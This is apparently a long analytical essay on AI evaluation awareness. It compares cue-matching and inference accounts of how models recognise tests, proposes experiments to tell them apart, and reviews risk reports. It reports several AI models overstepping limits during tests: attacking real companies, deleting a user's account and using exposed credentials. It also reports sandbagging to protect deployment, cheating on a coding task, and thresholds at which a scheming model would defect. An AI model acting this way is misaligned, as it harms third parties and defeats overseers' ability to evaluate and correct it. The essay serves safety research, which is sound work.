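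METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic covers how the company uses AI in its own research. It is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

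The UK AISI evaluation from July provides some outside evidence. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, UK AISI found that Mythos 5 frequently justified its actions by describing real people as simulated, and continued to do so after being told repeatedly that they were real and unrelated to the test. When Anthropic replayed that run from one point, Mythos 5 carried out the attack 83% of the time, and three other models did so 0–13% of the time. This makes it less likely that the false prompt in Anthropic's exercise was the whole explanation.

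### Tests with real consequences

These runs were tests, but they did harm outside the test environment. Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, but one system exposed credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

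Mythos 5 therefore correctly judged that it was in a test but wrongly believed that its actions affected no one. A measure of evaluation awareness based only on whether the model can tell a test from real use would count its answer as correct. In ordinary Codex sessions, by contrast, a model that suspected a test was usually wrong on both points.

Nobody was following these runs closely, either. Anthropic discovered the January run only in August. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, raised concerns about the apparent lack of real-time monitoring in an interview for *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026). A model that assumed the evaluators would notice and stop anything dangerous would also have been wrong.

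## The cases compared, and an experiment to separate the readings

Six cases bear on what models compute the test signal from: Mythos 5's attack on real systems that it mistook for simulated ones, Devbunova's prompts in benchmark format, the Wood Labs model that Hua and colleagues trained, Anthropic's work on features for fake content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Habdank's lunar habitat, and Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of a safety test with real Codex sessions.

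| Case | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Which reading predicts the result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Layout and origin of prompts | A probe's score on activations | Cue matching | The rewritten requests keep no trace of the user |
| Wood Labs | A company's name, and steering | Type hints in code | Both | Steering sets the signal by hand |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Strength of features for fake content | Remarks about tests, and misconduct | Both | The features may carry general wariness |
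| Lunar habitat | Telltale details of the simulator | Simulation words in reports and reasoning | Both | All the corrections came together |
| Codex | Test or real session, and the stated objective | Remarks in reasoning, and success | Both | The tasks match only approximately |
| Real systems taken for staged | Evidence in Mythos 5's transcript | Its stated judgement, and its actions | Inference for the judgement, neither for the actions | The prompt had wrongly announced a simulation |

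Four of the six results fit both readings, and the other two are less clear than they look in the table. A model reasoning about Devbunova's rewritten requests would have had only layout to go on, and Mythos 5 may have learned in training to treat the signs of a real system as markers.

In all three cases that included real requests, sessions or systems, a model or a probe classed some of them as tests or simulations. The Wood Labs, Sonnet 4.5 and habitat experiments involved no real sessions, so they could not have revealed such errors.

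### Answers, activations and actions

The results seem to conflict mainly because the researchers measured different things. Devbunova read activations, Hsu and Arnesen counted remarks in written reasoning, and Anthropic recorded both what Mythos 5 said about its target and what it did to that target. These measures can give different results for the same model. For example, someone who watched only Mythos 5's actions would have concluded that it ignored the evidence.

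Nayan and colleagues found similarly weak links between measures across open models, with only one of 15 pairs correlating significantly. They also report that in almost every model, the best probe separated tests from real use better than the model's own answers did, and they take this to mean that models represent more than they express. The comparison doesn't quite support that, because the probe scores come from SAD prompts and the answers concern chat transcripts, so one task may be easier. Choosing the best layer also favours the probe.

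Even with the same kind of measurement, results can depend on how the answers are scored. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests that were framed in different ways. When they scored the answers by searching for keywords, one of 140 comparisons was significant. When a language model judged the answers, 21 were, including one in which the word "hypothetical" raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 percentage points. A study with a crude scorer could easily conclude that descriptions of the situation have no effect.

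The models differ too. If a probe on a model with 8 billion parameters tracks layout, that is hardly evidence about Mythos 5.

### The disjunction problem

The main difficulty is that artificiality and testing usually occur together, which a better measure would not change. If they always occurred together, no amount of data of the same kind would show which one a model's state tracked.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the name to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. Causal theories hold, roughly, that a mental state is about dogs because dogs cause it. But a fox in poor light may cause the same state. We would like to say the person has mistaken a fox for a dog, but the causal theory equally allows the state to mean "dog or fox", in which case the person has made no mistake.

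A test corresponds to the dog, and a real request full of placeholder names corresponds to the fox. If the signal is high for the real request, the model may have mistaken the request for a test, or the signal may represent "test or artificial-looking", in which case it is correct.

Fred Dretske proposed that the learning period settles what a mental state represents. For example, a teacher trains a learner to respond to dogs and not to foxes or stuffed dogs. If a fox triggers the same state after the lessons end, that response is an error. Fodor objected that there is no principled way to say when learning ends. This objection has less force for a language model, because its developers usually stop changing its weights at a known point.

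His other objection applies fully here. If a fox had appeared just before the end of the lessons, it would also have triggered the state, so we could equally say that the learner acquired "dog or fox". The teacher's intention to teach "dog" doesn't rule this out, because it is a fact about the teacher. Similarly, the label "evaluation" on a probe's training data records what the researcher wanted the probe to find.

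Fodor's own solution is asymmetric dependence. Foxes set off the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would still set it off. The state therefore means "dog". The dependence must hold now, however it arose, so someone who learned to recognise dogs entirely by looking at foxes could still be thinking of dogs. Likewise, a model that learned about tests only from contrived examples could still have a signal that stands for tests.

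Researchers can apply Fodor's idea to language models by investigating whether an artificial look raises the signal only because it is evidence of a test, or whether tests raise the signal only because they look artificial.

The idea gives no answer for things that nobody can tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not distinguish and both called "jade". If jadeite stopped setting off a state, nephrite would stop too, and vice versa, so neither depends asymmetrically on the other. The same is true of real use and a perfect imitation of it.

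In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober distinguish the disjunction problem from a related one they call the distality problem. A dog causes a pattern on the retina, the pattern causes a mental state, and the problem is to explain why the state is about the dog rather than the pattern. Similarly, a test causes certain words to appear in a prompt, and those words raise the signal. They examined eight theories in which the probabilities relating a state to its possible causes determine what the state is about, along with 240 combinations of these theories. Some could handle one problem, but none could handle both.

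Their subject is perceptual belief, and they think one possible reply to the result has some promise, so this report should not rely on it heavily. Still, the result suggests that a higher correlation between a signal and the label "test" does not by itself show what the signal represents. Researchers need to break the usual correlations and see how the signal responds.

There is some evidence that "made up" and "test" are connected inside at least one model. Nayan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 2,587 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in 1.7% of its reasoning for the real versions and 3.9% for the hypothetical ones. Calling a task hypothetical is a claim about artificiality, so the figures are consistent with the model sometimes inferring a test from that claim, or with it having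 a single state that covers both "made up" and "test".

Knowing which changes to a situation would change a model's verdict is enough to predict its verdict in a new one, so we can make progress on this question without settling what mental content is.

### Why a wrong verdict doesn't decide between the readings

A good reasoner can also mistake a real situation for a test, as a small calculation shows, so the mistake alone doesn't establish that a model is matching cues.

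Suppose that an agent finds the password to a company's payroll system, and that 99 in 100 scenarios of this kind have been tests. This one is real. The agent also sees something that is 50 times likelier if the scenario is real than if it is a test. A sound reasoner starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a test and divides them by 50:

*99/50 = 1.98, so P(test) = 1.98/2.98 ≈ 66%*.

The reasoner still considers a test more likely, which is correct given what it knows. If it then sees a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength, the odds of a test fall to 1.98/50, or about 0.04, which is a probability of about 4%.

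A cue-matcher might also start at 99%, but it stays there after both pieces of evidence unless one of them resembles a cue from its training. Although both detectors classify the real situation as a test after the first piece, the reasoner's estimate has fallen from 99% to 66%. Someone who recorded only the verdict would miss this change.

The second piece of evidence counts for much less if the two pieces tend to occur together. If, once the first is known, the second is only twice as likely in a real scenario as in a test, the odds of a test become 0.99 and its probability is still just under 50%. Details of one environment often have a common source, as the realistic details in Mythos 5's run may have had, so a reasonable model can be slow to revise its estimate.

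The shifts are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of the odds goes from 4.6 to 0.7 to −3.2 in the example with independent evidence, so each piece lowers it by the same 3.9. This also shows how close the two readings can be. A simple cue-matcher adds up weights,

*s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*,

where *b* is the starting level, *xᵢ* is 1 if cue *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, and *wᵢ* is the weight that training has given that cue. A reasoner with independent evidence also adds up weights. But it can work out a new weight on the spot, by considering how likely the evidence would be in a test and in real use, whereas a cue-matcher has no weight for anything outside its list. An experiment therefore has to present evidence that is not on the list.

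### An experiment in five parts

No published study seems to have run all the parts of this experiment together, although several have supplied materials. The table lists what each reading predicts for the test signal.

| Part of the experiment | Cue matching predicts | Inference predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Families of cues withheld from the probe's training | Near chance on the withheld family, or high for anything artificial | High for tests with the withheld cues, lower for real use that looks artificial |
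| Real events that look contrived | High, and still high after evidence of a real origin | Perhaps high at first, then falling as evidence accumulates |
| Tests replayed from real logs | Low, rising with placeholder names but not with a contradiction in normal-looking text | Low, rising with a contradiction that has no ordinary explanation |
| Diagnostic evidence that never served as a cue | No change | A change in the direction of the evidence |
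| Removal of cue features | A fall to the level of real use in every test | A large fall only where the cues were the main evidence |

The researchers would need a model whose activations they can read. They would measure the signal at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and again after it has reasoned. If the signal changed only after the reasoning, the model would have made its inference in writing, and the signal might just be responding to the words "this is a test" in the model's own text. It is quite likely that the model first makes a fast match to surface signs and then a slower inference, which a single measurement would miss.

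Most comparisons would measure how much the signal shifts between two prompts that differ in one respect. Running the same prompt twice shows how large a shift noise alone can produce. In Nayan and colleagues' control with identical harmless prompts, the measured rates differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and by 0.83 at most. Activations would need their own noise estimate.

The researchers would build the probe first, since the rest of the experiment depends on it. They would sort artificiality cues into families, such as quiz layout, placeholder names, implausible stakes and faults in simulated tools. They would train the probe without one family, test it on that family, and repeat this for each family. The training data would have to include real requests with artificial content, labelled as real, because otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting artificiality. Each kind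 of prompt should come from several sources, with some sources kept entirely for testing. The paired design of Devbunova's probe was a good idea, but the probe could have learned to recognise the sources of its prompts.

A probe that passed would be detecting something that many cues have in common. This wouldn't be evidence of inference, because many learned markers could feed one general signal. The model itself was trained on every family of cues, so to withhold a cue from it as well, researchers would have to invent one, as Hua and colleagues did with Wood Labs.

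### Real events that look staged, and tests that look real

For real events that look contrived, researchers could start with sessions like the Codex ones in which models voiced a mistaken suspicion. They should choose sessions in which the model wrote that the situation was a test or made up, rather than every session that contains metagaming. OpenAI defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the scenario, whether the model is in training, evaluation or deployment, so a model that mentions a reviewer during real work is metagaming even if it doesn't think it is in a test.

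The researchers would then gradually add evidence of the session's origin, using genuine documents the model had not seen from the same project. As a control, they would add the same amount of text from an unrelated project. If both kinds of text lowered the signal equally, the model would be responding to the amount of realistic material it had read rather than the material's relevance to the session.

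Researchers can learn how the signal behaved in a real session by rerunning it, as long as they keep a record of everything the model read. Rerunning the session makes it part of a test, but the model receives the same text as it did live.

Tests replayed from real logs are the opposite case, because they are tests that don't look like tests. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and a similarly low share of the replays. The low rate doesn't show which reading is right, but it makes the replays a good neutral baseline for an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

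One copy of a replay might replace the customers' names with obvious placeholders. Another might keep every name but include an email that answers a question the agent has not yet sent. The email would look normal except to a reader who keeps track of the order of events. It is the kind of mistake a prepared script would produce. Laboratories already have much of what they would need to run this experiment. According to Kumari, Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes scenarios that start from real internal transcripts and run on realistic infrastructure.

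A contradiction in time may still have been a cue if the model's training environments contained the same fault. Researchers outside an AI lab can't check this, so they would have to test the model on several unrelated contradictions. A model that reacted to all of them is very unlikely to have learned each one separately.

### Evidence that never served as a cue

The most informative part uses evidence that nobody would put on a list of markers.

 

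An agent could be given a set of invoices to pay in which two, from unconnected suppliers, contain the same unusual mistake in the tax calculation. Each invoice looks normal by itself, but the shared mistake suggests that one person made up both. In the control version, the two invoices contain different mistakes, which keeps the amount of error the same and removes only the coincidence.

The researchers would also write both versions with a note that the two suppliers use the same accounting program. The note has nothing to do with testing, but it gives the shared mistake an innocent explanation. Let *s* be the signal without the note and *s′* the signal with it. The quantity of interest is

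*I = (s_same − s_different) − (s′_same − s′_different)*.

On the inference reading, *I* is positive because the shared mistake raises the signal and the note cancels most of the rise. On the cue-matching reading, both brackets are close to zero, and so is *I*. Even if a model had learned to associate repeated mistakes with synthetic data, that association alone would not make its verdict change because of an accounting program.

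A result of zero would be harder to interpret, because the model might have overlooked the shared mistake. The researchers should therefore ask the model, in a separate run, whether the invoices share an error, and exclude any items it can't answer.

Evidence of a known strength would allow a closer check. The prompt could state that a blue tag appears on 50% of a company's real support tickets and 1% of its staged ones, so the tag is 50 times as likely on a real ticket. Other prompts would give 10% and 1%, or 2% and 1%, and half of the prompts would use a different colour. Every prompt mentions staged tickets, so the mention can't explain a difference between them. A reasoner's signal should fall further as the ratio grows, while a cue-matcher gives no weight to blue tags at any ratio. The design's weakness is that it tells the model how to use the evidence. A model could follow the stated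 rule here and still rely on familiar markers when given no rule, so the invoices remain the more natural test.

### Removing the cue features

The last part of the experiment tests Fodor's question directly inside the model. Researchers would look for features in the earlier layers that respond to particular cues, such as placeholder names or quiz layout. They would fix each feature at its average level from real sessions and measure the test signal in a later layer. This would control some of the signal's possible inputs, whereas most steering studies set the signal itself and observe the model's behaviour.

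The experiment needs two kinds of test prompt. In the first kind, the artificiality cues are the only sign of a test. The second kind contains further evidence, such as the shared mistake in the invoices. When the cues are removed, the signal should fall in the first kind on either reading, because a model that reasons from evidence has none left. The second kind separates the readings, because such a model's signal should stay well above the level of real use.

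The experiment could also suppress the test signal and check whether the cue features remain active. If they only detect placeholder names, they should stay active. If their activity also falls, they are probably part of the test signal and the researchers labeled them too narrowly.

If the cue is not fully removed, the result could falsely support inference. A model may represent one cue in many places, so the signal might stay high only because some trace of the cue remains. Before interpreting the result, researchers should check that a new probe can no longer detect the cue in the layers that feed the signal. Removing an equal number of unrelated but equally active features would show how much of any fall in the signal comes from general disruption.

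### Identical inputs and the limits of accuracy

As with OpenAI's replayed chats, no detector can distinguish a test from a real session if both give it exactly the same input. In Roche and Sober's terms, the near cause screens off the distant one:

*P(signal | input, test) = P(signal | input)*.

Running a test can affect the signal only by changing the input. A model can therefore fail to recognise a perfect replay without having reasoned badly. If it does recognise a replay, it has either found an imperfection in it or guessed.

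Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for the experiment. In the payroll example, a detector that always answered "test" would be right 99 times in 100 without using any evidence.

AUROC also would not change if a statement raised every score equally. When Nayan and colleagues told models in the system prompt that they were being tested, AUROC fell in 21 of 35 models and rose in 14. The statement therefore affected how well the models separated the two groups, but these results don't measure how far it moved them towards answering "test". Measuring that requires comparing each prompt's score with and without the statement, and then doing the same for a change unrelated to where the prompt came from.

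## What each reading implies for a new and real opportunity to defect

A model defects if it knowingly acts against the people it works for. Its first real opportunity to do so on a large scale would probably be unlike anything it had encountered in real use. The following argument suggests that its test signal could easily get such a situation wrong:

1. Models encounter dramatic chances to misbehave almost only in scenarios that somebody constructed.
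2. Models learn their test signal largely from those scenarios.
3. A real opportunity would share features with them, such as high stakes and unusual access.
4. It would also have features that none of them had.
5. The test signal may therefore mark the real opportunity as a test, or take a value that nothing in training determined.

Both readings allow this conclusion, but the model can use the unfamiliar features as evidence and correct a mistaken judgment only if the inference reading is right.

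### How well the evidence supports the premises

The first premise is plausible for dramatic opportunities to defect but not for small ones. To test whether models would sabotage safety research, Souly and colleagues had to simulate a job inside an AI lab. But coding agents can cut corners in real projects every day, for instance by claiming to have run a check that they skipped. Models therefore have some experience with real opportunities to defect, but nobody knows how much of it carries over to larger ones.

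The second premise has the least support. Models are trained on news and court reports about real fraud and sabotage before anyone tests them, and Heidari's base models already separated benchmark prompts from users' messages to some extent. If the test signal depends on what models learned from those reports, a real opportunity may look less like a test than the argument assumes.

The third reading has some experimental support, since the models in Souly's study classed tasks with a chance of sabotage as more test-like than real sessions. However, all those tasks were tests, so the result doesn't show how a real opportunity would look to a model.

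The fourth is close to true by definition. For example, before the hacking incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Mythos 5 ended up in such a situation and called it simulated. This is the closest we have to a direct test of the conclusion, though the prompt had wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation.

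### If the opportunity registers as a test

A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would also behave well when it mistook a real opportunity to defect for a test. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an experimental version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to seek reward. It cheated significantly less on a coding task when the researchers presented the task as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the test was meant to check for restraint. Presenting the task this way made no significant difference to the model before that training. The experimental model would probably pass up a real opportunity that looked like a test for cheating, but the same concern for its score could lead it to take one that looked like a test of skill.

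A model can recognise a test and still misbehave. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The model called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" in its reasoning but still took covert actions and underperformed on purpose to protect its deployment.

Mistaking a real situation for a test therefore protects people only if the model both thinks someone is judging its conduct and cares about that judgement. If the model thinks only that the situation is unreal, as Mythos 5 did, the same mistake makes harm more likely.

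### If it registers as neither

A simple linear detector shows how the signal could take an arbitrary value. Suppose a new situation's activations have one part, *x_old*, in directions along which the training examples varied, and another, *x_new*, in directions along which they never did. The signal is

*s = w·x_old + w·x_new*.

Training adjusts the weights *w* only for the first term, because the second was zero in every example. In the new situation, the second term could be large and raise or lower the signal for reasons unrelated to tests. A language model isn't linear and uses its weights for many tasks, so the second term might carry useful information, but training doesn't guarantee this.

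For a reasoner, "neither" means it is unsure. In the discussion of *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, one participant distinguishes between how accurately a model recognises tests, how accurately it recognises deployment, and how well it knows its own accuracy. A model could be right about nearly all tests but misjudge its first real opportunity, without realising that its judgement was worse there. Another participant suggests that a model might not cause harm until it is highly certain that it is deployed.

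How certain it would need to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a model with harmful aims would gain *G* by acting if the situation is real and lose *L* if it is a test, and let *p* be the probability it gives to a test. Acting is worthwhile for it only if *(1 − p)G* is greater than *pL*, or

*p < G/(G + L)*.

If the loss is nine times the gain, the model holds back until *p* falls below 10%. The payroll agent's estimate went from 99% to 66% to 4%, so it fell below that threshold only at the last step.

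Tests are weak evidence of how such a model would behave, because it may never become that certain in a test. UK AISI found no sabotage of research by Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or a preview of Opus 4.5, but cautions that sophisticated models might sabotage only when confident of success, which its method might not catch. Behavior in ordinary use is also weak evidence, because ordinary use rarely gives the model an opportunity to defect.

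### If the model recognises it as real

A model that correctly recognises a real opportunity will act on its motives and on what it thinks it is allowed to do. Researchers have studied this case by suppressing models' awareness of tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, suppression made that model more willing to help people misuse it, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a less reassuring result from a study of scheming, in which covert behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's reasoning about being evaluated.

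Neither experiment gave a model positive evidence that it had a real opportunity to defect. Claude Opus 4.7 had such evidence when it recognised a real company during an exercise, and it usually continued because it assumed it had permission. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task. A model can therefore do harm in a situation it judges to be real without having harm as a goal.

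### Whether good conduct in tests carries over

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need a model to reject catastrophic options, but they can't safely offer it those options to see what it does. They have to rely on its behaviour where failure is safe, and they may not get a second try.

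Carlsmith doesn't think the difficulty is always severe. He can be confident that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him, even though Bob has never had the chance. His main example is a model with a button that would give it more computing power. Developers train it not to press the button, but none of the training conversations are with Miami Dolphins fans. They can check whether it also leaves the button alone with fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills. If it does, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

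The example depends on the last step being like the earlier ones. Carlsmith grants that a step from safe to dangerous situations may differ from every step developers can study. The test signal is a clear case of such a difference, because every situation developers hold back for a later check is still a test. If a model's restraint depends on thinking it is being tested, it could pass all those checks and fail the first time it no longer thinks so.

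Carlsmith thinks developers can't count on getting around this with a fake opportunity that the model takes for real, partly because some things are much easier to check than to fake. For example, a test can't include the factors of a number that nobody has managed to factor, but a model that received them in real life could verify them by multiplication. A reasoner could use a new feature like this to recognise a real opportunity, while a cue-matcher would ignore it.

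Carlsmith proposes measuring how well a model tells fake options from real ones. Developers could show the model a button that supposedly lets it take over the world and ask whether the button is real, without letting the model press it. This would be informative, but a model's answer to a direct question may differ from what it assumes during a task, as Mythos 5's did.

Carlsmith, who moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, says that work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, particularly influenced his thinking about scheming. He draws on unpublished work by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt and thanks Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris for discussing why real options may be hard to fake. He worries most about models that deliberately mislead their developers. If developers could rule that out, he would consider good behaviour in tests much stronger evidence, though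 still not sufficient.

*Generalization and caution agenda* frames the problem in terms of behaviour instead of goals. It asks whether good behaviour under supervision continues without supervision, and treats the move from one to the other as a critical shift in the kind of situation a model encounters. An advantage of this framing is that researchers can study such shifts directly. But if the model can tell that a supposedly unsupervised situation is part of a study, it is still under supervision as far as it knows.

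### More evidence, more time and better tests

A capable model can look for more evidence before acting on its first impression. This helps most if the model aims to avoid harm. Even a 30% chance that a situation is real should stop such a model from doing something destructive, whereas a model with harmful aims would usually need to be much more certain that the situation was real before it acted. But more evidence won't help a cue-matcher, or a reasoner that interprets the evidence one-sidedly, as Anthropic's research model did.

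If an opportunity lasts, a reasoner also has time to correct a mistaken verdict. Carlsmith notes that a scheming model can't wait forever, because testing may continue with better technology and human safety work may advance too far. Zvi observes that people facing an irreversible choice often wait until they have overwhelming evidence or are about to lose the option. A reasoner's mistaken verdict of "test" is therefore most likely to prevent harm when the opportunity is brief. On the cue-matching reading, the mistaken verdict could persist for as long as the cues are present.

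Developers can also make tests more realistic, so that a model's behavior in them reveals more about what it would do in real situations. But if they train the model in those tests, it may learn to recognize them by subtler cues. Carlsmith thinks that training against a method of detecting scheming is much more likely to select for models that hide the problem than using the method only to check the result, though both can. By the same reasoning, developers should keep some realistic tests out of training, although even these would gradually become less informative if developers kept changing a model until it passed them.

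Misclassification is still not a good basis for safety, because the protection ends when the model learns to tell real systems from staged ones. A later model could learn this from published accounts of the hacking incidents, which describe real systems that looked staged to a model. After training on those accounts, it would have less reason to assume that a similar system was fake.

### Training a model always to suspect a test

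One proposal is to train models to suspect a test in every situation. If this worked, *p* would never fall below the threshold of a model with harmful aims, so the model would never find an opportunity worth taking. It would also behave the same way in tests and in deployment, because it would treat both as tests.

A model that always thinks somebody may be checking its work can still care about consequences, but one that always thinks nothing is real will repeat Mythos 5's mistake in ordinary use, and it may distrust true information as Gemini 3 Pro did. Teaching a model only the suspicion of being checked could be difficult, because most tests it could learn from are both scored and made up.

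Some models may already suspect nearly all the time that they are being tested, at least when asked. In a comment on *Concept Poisoning*, a reader reports that DeepSeek's R1 labelled 70–80% of the real prompts in one dataset as evaluations, and notes that asking the question encourages this answer. Researchers could check whether R1 behaves unusually well on the prompts it mislabels, as it should if suspicion alone produces good conduct.

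The proposal has a different weakness on each reading. If the model matches cues, training might raise its signal for every input, but a signal that never varies can't help the model choose between actions, and its behaviour might come to depend on some other difference between tests and real use. If the model reasons about whether it is being tested, it would have to stay suspicious despite the evidence. A model that knows it serves millions of people can work out that most of its sessions are real, and a more capable model will find this easier.

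Carlsmith mentions a version, based on a 2024 idea of Matolcsi's, that doesn't require the model to be wrong. People in the distant future might use far better technology to build tests that today's models couldn't recognise, so a model could never quite rule out being in one. Carlsmith calls this idea esoteric. It would influence a model only if the model expected people to stay in control and build such tests, and cared about what happened to it in them.

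Even then, the doubt might be very small. If the model gave such a test a probability of 0.1%, then by the threshold formula the loss would have to be at least 999 times the gain to deter it from defecting.

### Behaving the same either way

Anthropic aims for Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Its September assessment of the hacking incidents states more broadly that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail". If a model's good conduct didn't depend on whether it thought it was being tested, being wrong about that would do little damage, and its conduct in tests would be a much better guide to its conduct in real situations.

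Researchers can measure consistency by changing what a model believes about its situation and keeping the rest of the task the same. By this measure, the reward-seeking version of Opus 4.8 was less consistent than the model it came from.

Behaving the same way in real and simulated environments isn't enough by itself, because a model can be reckless in both. Several times, Mythos 5 saw signs of the real internet, noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, and carried on.

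A model also shouldn't ignore the difference between a test and real use altogether, since breaking into a fictional company's server is acceptable in an exercise but breaking into a real one without permission isn't. A more sensible standard is for an unsure model to do only what would be acceptable if the situation were real. A model following this standard would sometimes abandon a legitimate exercise that was very realistic, but this seems a small drawback compared with attacking real companies.

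Some evidence suggests that training can help. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to its training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training. That evaluation is also a test, so the result is only indirect evidence about real situations.

### How Anthropic's Risk Report weighs the problem

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how one developer handles this uncertainty. The report was published on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) sets out the report's argument about misalignment, which separates two kinds that Anthropic might not know about. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears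 only under conditions narrow enough to go undetected in both.

For the pervasive kind, Anthropic argues that a model that showed nothing similar in training is highly unlikely to misbehave in deployment. It also considers its alignment assessment robust against evaluation awareness, which it thinks only partly undermines such assessments. Its arguments about the context-dependent kind are similar but weaker, and it is less confident that the expected harm is low.

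A real opportunity to defect falls mainly under the second kind, where Anthropic's arguments are weakest. Zvi objects that the "context" could be the model's confidence that it isn't in training or a test. Testing would then reveal the problem only if some tests convinced the model that they were real. He adds that evaluation awareness probably undermines an assessment much more for a dangerously misaligned model than for an ordinary one. This seems right, because the misaligned model has the most to gain from behaving differently in tests.

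Anthropic has another argument about context-dependent misalignment that doesn't depend on how a model classifies its situation. To cause a catastrophe, a model would have to get many things right, and Anthropic thinks current models aren't capable enough. The argument is reasonable for now, but it will weaken as models improve.

METR (2026) also questioned how much the tests can show when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as an outside organisation. It disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, and thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. These misses are stronger evidence of the assessment's limits than a general worry about awareness, though they may have had causes other than the model recognising a test.

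Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that how much a worrying audit transcript matters depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in deployment and whether the model would behave the same way there. Both are hard to judge for a dramatic opportunity to defect, because such opportunities are so rare in real use that nobody knows how likely they are, and the model may recognise the audit when one stands out.

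In the August report, Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Zvi would be inclined to call it "medium". Kumari reports that Anthropic will keep making its tests more realistic but also maintain separate arguments that don't depend on them, such as ones based on monitoring in deployment. Because little is known about how a model would classify its first real opportunity to defect, the separate arguments are probably the more important part of the plan.
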